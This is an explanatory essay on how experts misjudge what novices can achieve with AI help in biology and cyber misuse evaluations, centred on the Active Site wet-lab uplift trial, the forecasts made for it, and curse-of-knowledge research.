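# How expert evaluators misjudge what novices can do with AI models

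## What is being judged: novices, uplift and the evidence for it

Before a powerful AI model is released to the public, its developer and sometimes a government institute try to work out whether it would let an unskilled person do serious harm, such as producing a dangerous virus or breaking into a company's network. Nobody can safely watch that happen, so they often rely on experts who test the model themselves, grade what it helps people write, or forecast what a beginner would manage with it. In 2025, one such forecast could be compared with a real result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, usually without special knowledge of the subject) how many beginners would complete three core tasks in a laboratory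 trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The median forecast was that 12% of beginners with only the internet would complete them, and 27% of those who also had AI models. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with AI models did so.

The forecasters overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. They also expected AI to help a lot, but the trial detected no increase in completion.

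### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet or other ordinary tools alone. An uplift trial measures it by assigning some people to work with AI (the AI arm) and others to work without it (the control arm). The baseline is the success rate of novices without AI. It matters because a model adds very little if it explains what people could already learn from a textbook and a few videos.

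Researchers state the result in two ways. They can subtract one success rate from the other, which gives a difference in percentage points, or they can divide one by the other, which gives the risk ratio:

$$\text{difference} = p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{control}} \qquad\qquad \text{risk ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{control}}}$$

A risk ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. The Active Site result was minus 1.4 points, or a risk ratio of 0.79.

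These two measures can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. In the Active Site forecasts, the median virologist expected 30% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm to succeed, while the median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%. The virologists predicted more uplift in percentage points (10 against 8), but the superforecasters predicted more as a ratio (2 against 1.33). Which group thought AI would help more therefore depends on the measure. The number of extra successes depends on the difference in points. If 1,000 people try, a 10-point increase means 100 more of them succeed, whatever the ratio.

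A gain in percentage points can also mislead if the baseline isn't given. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI access raised novices' completion of the study's easiest attack chain (the sequence of steps a cyberattack needs from start to finish) by 18 percentage points, though their uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. An 18-point gain could be a rise from 2% to 20%, which is a risk ratio of 10, or from 60% to 78%, which is a risk ratio of 1.3.

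In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want the ratio of performance with the model to baseline performance to be the main measure, partly because it has no units and so allows comparison between unlike tasks. When the baseline is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable. That seems risky with the small samples common in this field. If the true baseline is 10%, a control arm of 20 people will still produce no successes about one time in eight, so the ratio could be infinite by chance. Comparing ratios between tasks is also less reliable than it seems. Their table of published ratios includes a 2.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but that is a ratio of scores on written plans for acquiring bioweapons, and a plan that scores 2.5 times as high is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work.

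Researchers don't agree on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND has used the word for any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Security Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, uses a stricter definition than any of these, in which "real uplift" happens only when AI enables an untrained person to perform a complex technical task competently. By that standard, AI that helps a beginner get from the second step of a procedure to the eighth, but no further, provides no real uplift.

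### Who counts as a novice

A novice is a person with little or no training in the field concerned. A domain expert, such as a virologist or a penetration tester, has professional training in it. The dividing line between the two differs from study to study.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. This rule limited participants' hands-on experience but not their knowledge, and half of them came from biological fields. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study for Amazon of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning, set both a minimum and a maximum amount of coursework.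 Aguirre and colleagues put novices and more technical participants in separate skill tiers.

The Active Site trial and the biological part of the Amazon study define "novice" differently. The Amazon study required at least one college-level course in the life sciences but excluded people who had finished a degree in the subject. It would therefore exclude both an English graduate who has never taken a biology course and a biology graduate who has only ever worked at a computer, though both would qualify for the Active Site trial.

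*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses the loosest definition of a novice. It relied on people's own reports that they had little or no experience with complex biological experiments, and its pool included some expert red teamers, who are skilled at probing models for dangerous abilities. A red teamer may know no virology but still be unusually good at elicitation, which means getting the best help a model can give. In cyber security, the UK institute AISI uses "technical non-expert" for someone like a data analyst, who has technical skill but knows little about hacking. These are all reasonable groups to study, but a result for data analysts can't be assumed to hold for an English graduate, and reports on "novices" tend to drop the distinction within a sentence or two.

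### Four kinds of evidence, and the guess in each

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts biological safety evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Expert grading is used across these categories, but it needs separate treatment because it depends so heavily on the expert's own judgement.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. It is easy to repeat on each new model, and it involves no novices. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write these questions in technical language, and readers then treat the scores as a prediction of how useful the model will be to novices. Nobody has observed that step from score to usefulness. A virologist who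 writes a troubleshooting question has already decided which details of the failed experiment matter, while a beginner may not know that the cells in the dish are dying.

Expert red teaming gets closer to real use, since the tester holds a conversation with the model, pushes back and follows up. But an expert knows which questions to ask and can reject bad answers on sight, and must then guess what a person without those advantages would have got. Vaccaro and colleagues add that these exercises usually end once harmful content appears, so nobody finds out whether a user could act on it, and that the reports rarely include a baseline. Experts are the right people to look for the most dangerous thing a model will produce, but their red teaming is a poor way to learn what happens when novices use the model.

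In expert grading, real novices do the writing. They answer questions or draft plans, with or without AI, and domain experts mark the results. So the novice's reading, prompting and choosing are all observed, and the guess moves to the end: the grader has to say whether the thing on paper would work in the world. In the Amazon study, experts gave each part of an attack plan a probability of success between 0 and 100%. Nobody carried out any of the plans, for obvious ethical reasons, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are therefore projections. (That study was also an uplift trial, with a control arm. The categories overlap, and a trial whose outcome is an expert's mark inherits the weakness of the mark.)

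An uplift trial that counts actual successes removes the most guesswork, because researchers observe both the novice and the baseline. Some trials use in silico tasks, which are biology tasks that people do entirely on a computer or on paper. A few take place in a wet lab, where people handle cells, chemicals and other materials. These trials still depend on expert judgement, because researchers decide how many people to recruit based on the success rates they expect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the AI arm. The actual rates were about a third and an eighth of those figures, respectively, which left too few successes for a precise answer. Another limit, METR notes, is that a trial measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. Researchers cannot tell from a disappointing result which one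 fell short.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a programme that compares biological evaluations across countries, warns that none of these studies measures biological risk directly. To infer risk from a score or a success rate, somebody has to specify who the attacker is, where they are working and by what route they would cause harm, and then show that the model removes an obstacle on that route.

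### A rough model of a novice's success

It helps to split a novice's chance of success with AI into four parts. This is an illustration and the numbers are invented. For the novice to succeed through the model's help, the model has to know the right answer, the novice has to draw it out, the novice has to recognise it as right and follow it, and then the novice has to carry it out. If each chance assumes that the earlier steps went well, the overall chance is the product:

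$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model knows}) \times P(\text{draws out}) \times P(\text{follows}) \times P(\text{carries out})$$

Say the model knows the answer 90% of the time. The novice gets it out of the model half the time, recognises and follows it 70% of the time, and manages the physical work 20% of the time. Then

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.063,$$

or about 6%. Now a domain expert tries out the same model and forecasts how a novice would do. The expert is well aware that beginners are clumsy, and leaves the 0.2 alone. But prompting the model and spotting its good answers felt easy, so the expert puts in their own figures for those, 0.9 and 0.95:

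$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.2 \approx 0.154.$$

The resulting forecast is about 15%, nearly two and a half times too high, because of two errors that each looked modest. If the expert also forgot about the clumsiness and used 0.9 for the last step, the forecast would be 69%.

There is some evidence that the first three factors cause problems in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using those models, so some of the available help was lost between the model and the novice's answer. The first factor can fail too. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the Active Site transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

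The last factor is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. It behaves differently from the other factors because people need the same manual skill whether they found good instructions through a search engine, as in the control arm, or got them from a model. Suppose 31.5% of the AI arm and 25% of the control arm end up with correct instructions and follow them. If 20% of those people can do the physical work, the success rates are 6.3% and 5%. If 80% can, they are 25.2% and 20%. The risk ratio is 1.26 both times, while the difference grows from 1.3 points to 5.2. So an expert who overestimates beginners' manual skill will forecast both arms too high but may still get the ratio about right. This is one possible reading of the virologists' forecast of 30% and 40%. Only nine people finished all three core tasks in the Active Site trial, so its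 result can't rule out the virologists' ratio of 1.33 or the superforecasters' ratio of 2.

Experts can also err in the other direction, and the easiest way to do it is to picture a single attempt. A 5% chance sounds like failure. But if a novice tries 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Real attempts are rarely independent. A person who misunderstood the instructions on Monday will probably misunderstand them on Tuesday. In the extreme case, 5% of novices can always do the task and the rest never can, so the success rate is still 5% after 20 attempts. If half of novices have a 10% chance on each attempt and the other half have none, the first-attempt rate is also 5%, but about 44% succeed within 20 attempts. Learning from mistakes raises the rate further. A forecast about novices therefore means little without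 the number of attempts or the time allowed. The Active Site participants had eight weeks and unlimited attempts at each task.

The model also assumes that the novice does the work, and in computing this is no longer always true. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, running commands and correcting its own errors. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave such an agent the hacking challenges that Aguirre and colleagues had set their human participants. Those participants almost never completed the harder challenges, even with 2025 chatbots. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, with prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. In such a case, the last three factors amount to whether the person can install the program and tell it what to attack.

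## Why experts find beginners hard to predict

When experts assume that beginners would question a chatbot as skilfully as they would, they make a kind of mistake that psychologists have studied since at least the 1970s. There is good evidence that people who know something struggle to see how things look to people who don't, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. There is weaker evidence that experts sometimes make the opposite mistake and think beginners need more training than they do.

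### The curse of knowledge

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested whether the bias survives when people have money at stake. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of it.

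The first group never saw the 1980 earnings, so the second group should have ignored them. Write $X$ for the earnings, $I_0$ for what the first group knew and $I_1$ for what the second group knew. A perfect guesser would satisfy

$$E[E(X \mid I_0) \mid I_1] = E(X \mid I_0),$$

which means that a person who knows more should still arrive at exactly the prediction that the less informed people made. Camerer and colleagues modelled real guesses as a weighted average instead:

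$$E[E(X \mid I_0) \mid I_1] = w\,E(X \mid I_1) + (1-w)\,E(X \mid I_0).$$

Here $E(X \mid I_1)$ is the actual earnings, since the second group knew them. If $w$ is 0, there is no bias, and if $w$ is 1, people act as though everyone else knew what they know. Suppose the first group predicted $3 a share and the company earned $4. Someone in the second group who guesses that the first group predicted $3.40 has a $w$ of 0.4.

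The guesses leaned towards the actual earnings. Another 31 students made the same guesses without seeing the 1980 figures, and theirs scattered around the right answer without bias, so the extra knowledge seems to have caused the lean. Thirteen of the informed students learned the right answer after each guess, but they were no less biased than the 19 who didn't. Camerer and colleagues conclude that incentives don't help either. But they paid everyone, so the experiment shows only that people are still biased when they are paid.

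Trading reduced the bias more. Two groups of nine students, who also knew the 1980 earnings, traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction. After trading, their guesses were about half as biased as those of people who had guessed alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders were slightly more active than the others, which may be how trading reduced the bias.

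### Songs and phones

In Elizabeth Newton's 1990 experiment at Stanford, one person picked a well-known song such as "Happy Birthday" and tapped its rhythm on a table, and another person tried to name it. According to *Tappers and Listeners*, a short summary of the study, the tappers predicted that listeners would recognise the song 50% of the time, but listeners did so only 2.5% of the time. A Mind & Method podcast episode, *When Experts Forget What It Feels Like Not to Know*, reports that listeners named 3 songs out of 120 and that predictions ranged from 10% to 95%. If those figures are right, even the lowest prediction was four times the actual rate.

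Someone tapping out a song hears the tune in their head, but a listener hears only knocking. Written instructions can fail in the same way. "Cook until done" is enough for a cook, who knows what done looks like, but it's not much use to someone who has never cooked.

The tappers and the business students weren't experts, though; they had one extra piece of information rather than years of practice. Pamela Hinds's 1999 study is closer to what AI evaluators do, because she asked skilled people to predict how unskilled people would perform. The task was to learn basic functions of a cell phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message, at a time when many people had never used one. According to a summary by the training company OpenSesame, experts underestimated how long beginners would take, and the more expert they were, the worse their estimates got.

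Hinds also tried to correct the bias by asking some experts to recall learning the skill themselves and giving others a list of problems that beginners commonly run into. Neither method helped. Recall's failure is less surprising, because Camerer and colleagues say that people exaggerate how much they knew before they learned something. An expert who tries to remember being a beginner is therefore relying on a memory that the curse has already distorted. The list's failure is more worrying, because it is the obvious thing to give an expert who has to make a forecast. Pohl and Hell found in 1996 that explicit warnings about the bias didn't weaken it either.

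### Why the bias is so stubborn

One explanation is that experts forget the steps they take. In *Expert Blind Spot*, Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001) cite studies in which people talked aloud while solving problems. Beginners work deliberately, one step at a time, and can report afterwards what they did, while experts do parts of the task automatically and remember those parts less well.

If forgetting steps were the full explanation, experts would list fewer steps than beginners do. According to OpenSesame, experts in Hinds's study listed the same number but misjudged how hard each step would be to learn. So forgotten steps probably don't explain the phone result. They could still matter in longer tasks. OpenSesame breaks saving a voicemail into four steps, but a laboratory procedure can involve hundreds of small actions, so an expert has many more chances to leave one out.

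Newer evidence suggests that experts do leave things out when they explain their work. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used records of online maths tutoring in which a child had made a mistake, with replies from novice and expert tutors. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o read some of these conversations and write out the steps that experts seemed to follow. People with no experience of maths tutoring then replied to five mistakes. Some had GPT-4o's guidance, some had guidance that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors, and some had none. Each group had between 85 and 99 people. GPT-4o's guidance brought novices' scores closer to the experts' than the guidance from interviews did.

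This fits the idea that experts know more than they can say. But some of the difference may come from the format, because the experts' account had exactly three steps, and Cho and colleagues found that the model's guidance worked best when the number of steps wasn't fixed. GPT-4o also did the scoring, with experienced tutors checking a sample, and nobody measured whether children learned anything. Tutoring by text relies entirely on words, so the result may not carry over to manual skills.

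Experts also seem not to notice what they leave out. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that people with more education were generally accurate about how well they could explain things, but overestimated their understanding of the area they had studied most closely. Such an expert could easily mistake a chatbot's vague answer for a complete one, because they fill in the gaps without realising it.

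Tullis and Feder raise a different possibility in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, which covers four experiments on trivia questions. People may fall back on their own knowledge because they have few other clues about what novices know. If so, showing experts data on real novices should help a lot, whereas it may do little good if experts can't set their own knowledge aside. The feedback result from 1989 is only weak evidence against this explanation, because just 13 people got feedback, and learning what students predicted for one company doesn't reveal much about what they predicted for the next.

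### When experts underrate beginners

The experts described so far were all too optimistic about beginners, but research on algebra teachers shows how experts can also be too pessimistic. Suppose Anna buys four identical pens and a $3 notebook for $11 in total, and students have to find the price of each pen. They often solve this without writing the equation 4x + 3 = 11, by subtracting 3 from 11 and dividing by 4. To a mathematician, the equation alone looks easier than the story, because the mathematician assumes that students must turn the story into an equation before they can solve it.

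Nathan and colleagues describe a study in which 105 teachers ranked six types of problem by how hard they would be for students. Two samples of ninth graders, 76 and 171 students, had attempted such problems after a year of algebra. They solved more than 50% of the problems in words and fewer than 30% of the equations. The 39 high school teachers thought the equations would be easier, and their ranking had no relation to the students' results (a rank correlation of 0). The 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, ranked the problems much more accurately, with a correlation of 0.73. Barring ties, this means they put 13 of the 15 possible pairs of problem types in the right order.

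*Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (Nathan and Petrosino, 2003) makes it less likely that middle school teachers did better because they see more beginners. Among the 48 trainee teachers it studied, those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems. This held whatever programme the trainees were on and whatever they planned to teach. *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge* (Lo, 2006) found the same pattern among 40 trainees. But Lo also interviewed a trainee who scored highly on algebra and still expected the problems in words to be easier, so knowing the subject doesn't always lead to the blind spot.

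These teachers misjudged which route beginners would take, which is a different error from the one Hinds found. They assumed that students needed the formal method, so they underrated students who could manage without it. An expert who trained for ten years could similarly assume that a beginner needs all of that training, when a beginner with a patient chatbot might need only a small part of it. This is an extrapolation, since the algebra studies involved no manual skill, and researchers still dispute how far a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back. The rankings also show only which problems teachers thought were harder than others, not whether teachers expected too much or too little of students overall.

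Beginners aren't necessarily better judges of their own prospects. Billeter (2008) studied people learning to use products that require some skill and found that a first try left them discouraged about how fast they would learn. Novices asked after one bad afternoon in the laboratory whether they could ever do the task might therefore be too pessimistic.

### From phones and algebra to AI misuse

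AI misuse differs from these experiments in ways that could make the errors smaller or larger. Newton's listeners couldn't ask the tapper anything, whereas a novice can ask a chatbot what "until done" means, if they realise they don't know. The song and phone tasks were short, but someone with eight weeks can take three times as long as an expert predicted and still finish, so the expert can be badly wrong about time but right about success. Camerer and colleagues paid people for accuracy, but a biosecurity expert may think that missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, and may deliberately raise a forecast. Someone who saw only the forecast couldn't tell whether it was high because of caution or the curse of knowledge.

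Experts on AI misuse also get very little feedback. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), argue that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its patterns. Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts with good judgment. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite a study in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. Forecasters get years of practice in which they find out within a day whether they were right, but a virologist almost never finds out whether an untrained person with a chatbot could do a laboratory task.

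The feedback experts do get may mislead them. Larrick and Feiler note that managers see how the people they hired turn out but not how the rejected candidates would have done. Virologists are in a similar position, because the beginners they meet chose the subject, won a place to study it and have a supervisor nearby. When virologists picture a novice, they may be picturing a first-year doctoral student.

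The weighted average from the 1989 experiment gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. That experiment was about guessing other people's predictions, so applying it to success rates is only an analogy. Let $e$ be the expert's own chance of success at a task, $p$ the novices' actual success rate and $f$ the expert's forecast for novices:

$$f = w\,e + (1-w)\,p.$$

If the expert succeeds 85% of the time, novices succeed 5% of the time and $w$ is 0.3, the forecast is 29%, nearly six times the novices' actual rate. If a market halves the bias, so that $w$ is 0.15, the forecast is still 17%. When novices rarely succeed, even a small bias produces a large relative error.

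The same formula implies that a general tendency to overrate beginners would make experts expect too little uplift from AI. Suppose AI doubles the novices' success rate from 5% to 10% but leaves the expert's at 85%. With $w$ at 0.3, the expert forecasts 29% for the control arm and 32.5% for the AI arm, a risk ratio of 1.12 when the true ratio is 2. Yet the median forecasts for the Active Site trial implied a ratio of 2.25, and the trial detected no uplift. The curse in this simple form can't explain that overestimate. The forecasters must have been too optimistic about something specific to the AI arm, such as how well novices would question the models or how good the models' advice would be.

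There is a danger of explaining too much here. If experts can overrate beginners because of the curse and underrate them because of their own long training, then psychology has an explanation ready for any wrong forecast. The way round this is to say beforehand which error to expect where, and to compare forecasts with results for each part of a task as well as for the whole. The research supports four predictions, some much better than others:

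1. Experts will set the baseline too high. This has the most support, from the songs, the phones and the company earnings. It fails if novices without AI regularly do as well as experts forecast, or better.
2. Experts will imagine novices asking better questions than they really ask. No study of songs or phones tested this directly, but it follows if experts can't set aside what they know. Researchers can check it by giving experts and novices the same model and the same task and comparing what they type. If the two groups get equally good help, the prediction is wrong.
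3. Experts will underestimate how long novices take. Hinds's study supports this, at least for short tasks. A fair test needs a forecast of the time itself, because a generous deadline can hide the error.
4. Experts will overstate the barriers that call for hands-on skill. This is the most speculative, since it stretches a finding about equations to cover work at a laboratory bench. It would gain support if novices got through the physical steps more often than experts forecast, even while they did worse than forecast at finding and following the right instructions.

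## A laboratory trial and what experts forecast it would show

Testing these predictions requires experts who give numerical forecasts and novices who then attempt the task. The Active Site trial, the largest public trial of AI assistance in a wet lab, had both. The forecasters and the trial's designers were both wrong, in different ways. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the evidence for some of these errors is much stronger than for others.

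### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices in the Boston area, about four in five of them undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using chatbots before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. The control arm could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums without posting, but the organisers blocked chatbots, email and messaging apps. The AI arm could use the same websites plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, so the classifiers can't have limited what the AI arm achieved.

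The participants worked alone on five tasks, which together resemble the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into a small ring called a plasmid) and virus production (making a harmless virus). The other two were a warm-up with pipettes and a measurement of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production.

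The staff who judged the results didn't know which arm a sample came from. Two couriers who took no part in the judging collected the samples, which carried only a code, and the organisers mixed the two arms together. Without this blinding, an assessor who expected AI to help could have given the AI arm the benefit of the doubt. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, the share of each arm that completed all three core tasks, so they couldn't choose a more flattering one afterwards.

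### Few finishers, but more progress with AI

Five of the 76 people in the control arm completed the core tasks, as did four of the 77 in the AI arm. The table shows the success rates for each task, and its last column gives the risk ratio with its 95% interval, which is roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data.

| Task | Control arm | AI arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
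| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a P value of 0.059. The AI arm also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. This is the best evidence in the trial that AI helped anyone finish a task, but it isn't very strong. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests,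 and used a one-sided test, which detects only improvement and reaches significance more easily.

The researchers also divided the tasks other than pipetting into 22 smaller steps. The share of people who got past each step was larger in the AI arm for all of them except the last step of cloning. Because a person who gets far into a task counts towards every step along the way, these results are much weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be. A statistical model of the furthest step each person reached gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. So AI probably helped novices make progress, even though the trial detected no increase in the number who finished.

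After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted another model that pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. It estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, it estimated 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are somewhat alike, and the AI arm did better on most of them. Pooling is sensible with so few finishers, but it would mislead if AI really helped with growing cells and not with cloning, which is the pattern in the raw figures.

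The finishers were also a more select group than the separate success rates suggest. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. In the control arm that would be

$$0.553 \times 0.184 \times 0.118 \approx 0.012,$$

or about one person in 76, when in fact five people did it. Those five were among only nine in the control arm who produced virus. Of the other 67, nine succeeded at cloning. So the people who managed one hard task were much more likely to manage another, and an expert who estimates each step separately and multiplies will forecast too few finishers. It also means that the average novice's chances are a poor guide to what the most capable few can do.

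The participants were probably more capable than most beginners. The 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Each extra standard deviation nearly doubled a person's odds of succeeding at cell culture, while earlier biology experience made no detectable difference. A random group of adults might therefore have had an even lower baseline.

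Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for someone acting alone. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, the organisers had simplified the cloning, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Active Site also notes that people generally consider the virus simpler to build than influenza. On the other hand, participants could work only four hours a day and weren't allowed to study the subject at home, which a determined person would surely do. They may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. METR, which had a researcher among the trial's senior authors, thinks it isn't yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

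### Two errors in the forecasts

According to METR, there had been major disagreement before the trial about how well novices would do without AI. Parry and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the results of each arm before the results were in. The table compares the median forecasts with the figures Hong and colleagues used to plan the trial. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

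| | Control arm | AI arm | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval for the result | 3% to 15% | 2% to 13% | −9.9 to 6.9 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Each ratio for the forecasters divides one median by another, so it can differ from the ratio that a typical forecaster had in mind. Suppose three virologists forecast success rates of 20% without AI and 40% with it, 30% and 60%, and 35% and 38%. Their median forecasts are 30% and 40%, a ratio of 1.33, but two of the three expected AI to double the success rate. Without the individual forecasts, nobody can tell whether something similar happened with the real virologists.

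A forecast for the AI arm can be too high because the forecaster set the baseline too high, because they expected too much of AI, or both. If $f$ stands for a forecast and $p$ for the result, the two errors multiply:

$$\frac{f_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{AI}}} = \frac{f_{\text{control}}}{p_{\text{control}}} \times \frac{f_{\text{AI}}/f_{\text{control}}}{p_{\text{AI}}/p_{\text{control}}}.$$

The median forecast of 27% was 5.2 times the AI arm's actual success rate. The forecasts were too high by a factor of 1.8 for the novices' baseline and 2.8 for AI's effect. The virologists' forecast was 7.7 times too high, mostly because they overestimated the baseline, by a factor of 4.6, compared with 1.7 for AI's effect. The superforecasters mostly overestimated how much AI would help, by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 1.2 for the baseline.

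These factors treat the observed rates as exact, though, and one more finisher in either arm would have changed them noticeably. The intervals in the last row of the table show how much room there is for luck. For the two success rates they come from Wilson's method, which Hong and colleagues also used. With $n$ people, an observed success rate of $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

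Five successes out of 76 in the control arm give an interval from 2.8% to 14.5%, and four out of 77 in the AI arm give one from 2.0% to 12.6%. The control arm's interval excludes the virologists' 30% and the planning figure of 18.8%, but includes the superforecasters' 8% and the overall median of 12%. If the novices' true success rate without AI were 12%, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The median forecast may therefore have been roughly right about the baseline, with the observed rate a little low by chance.

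Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between the forecasts and the result in the AI arm. That arm's interval excludes every forecast in the table, including the superforecasters' 16%. If the true rate were 16%, the probability of four or fewer out of 77 participants finishing would be about three in a thousand.

Yet the interval for the risk ratio runs up to 2.62, so it doesn't exclude any of the forecast ratios. For example, true success rates of 4% without AI and 9% with it would both fit the results, and their ratio would be 2.25, as the median forecasts implied. The trial is compatible with either the median forecast of 12% without AI or the ratio of 2.25, but not both, because together they imply a success rate of 27% with AI, which is too high to fit the results. At least one of the two was therefore wrong, but nine finishers are too few to show which.

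The trial is more informative about percentage points than about ratios. The interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points, so we can say with some confidence that the superforecasters' forecast of 8, the virologists' 10 and the overall 15 were all too high. We can't say with the same confidence that all three were too high as ratios. The interval excludes the percentage-point forecasts because the baseline was so low that even if AI had doubled the 6.6% success rate, it would have added fewer than seven finishers per hundred people.

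### Were the virologists right about AI?

The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but their implied ratio of 1.33 is almost identical to the pooled model's 1.32. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that they misjudged only beginners' manual skill. It doesn't confirm that suggestion, because the model's interval of 0.69 to 2.35 also includes the superforecasters' ratio of 2 and the overall ratio of 2.25.

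The match may also come from two errors that cancelled out. With the same invented figures as before (85% for the expert's own success and a weight of 0.3), the weighted average from the previous section gives a control-arm forecast of

$$0.3 \times 85\% + 0.7 \times 6.6\% \approx 30\%,$$

which is what the median virologist said. The same sum for the AI arm gives 29%, or 32% if AI really raised success by the pooled model's factor of 1.32. The virologists forecast 40%. On this account, overrating beginners pushed their ratio down towards 1, overrating AI pushed it up again, and the result landed near 1.33. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a good ratio isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement about AI.

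### The designers' own misjudgement

Hong and colleagues had better information than the forecasters because they had consulted experts and run pilot tests. Their planning figures for the core tasks as a whole were still far too high, and their figures for the separate tasks show where the error arose.

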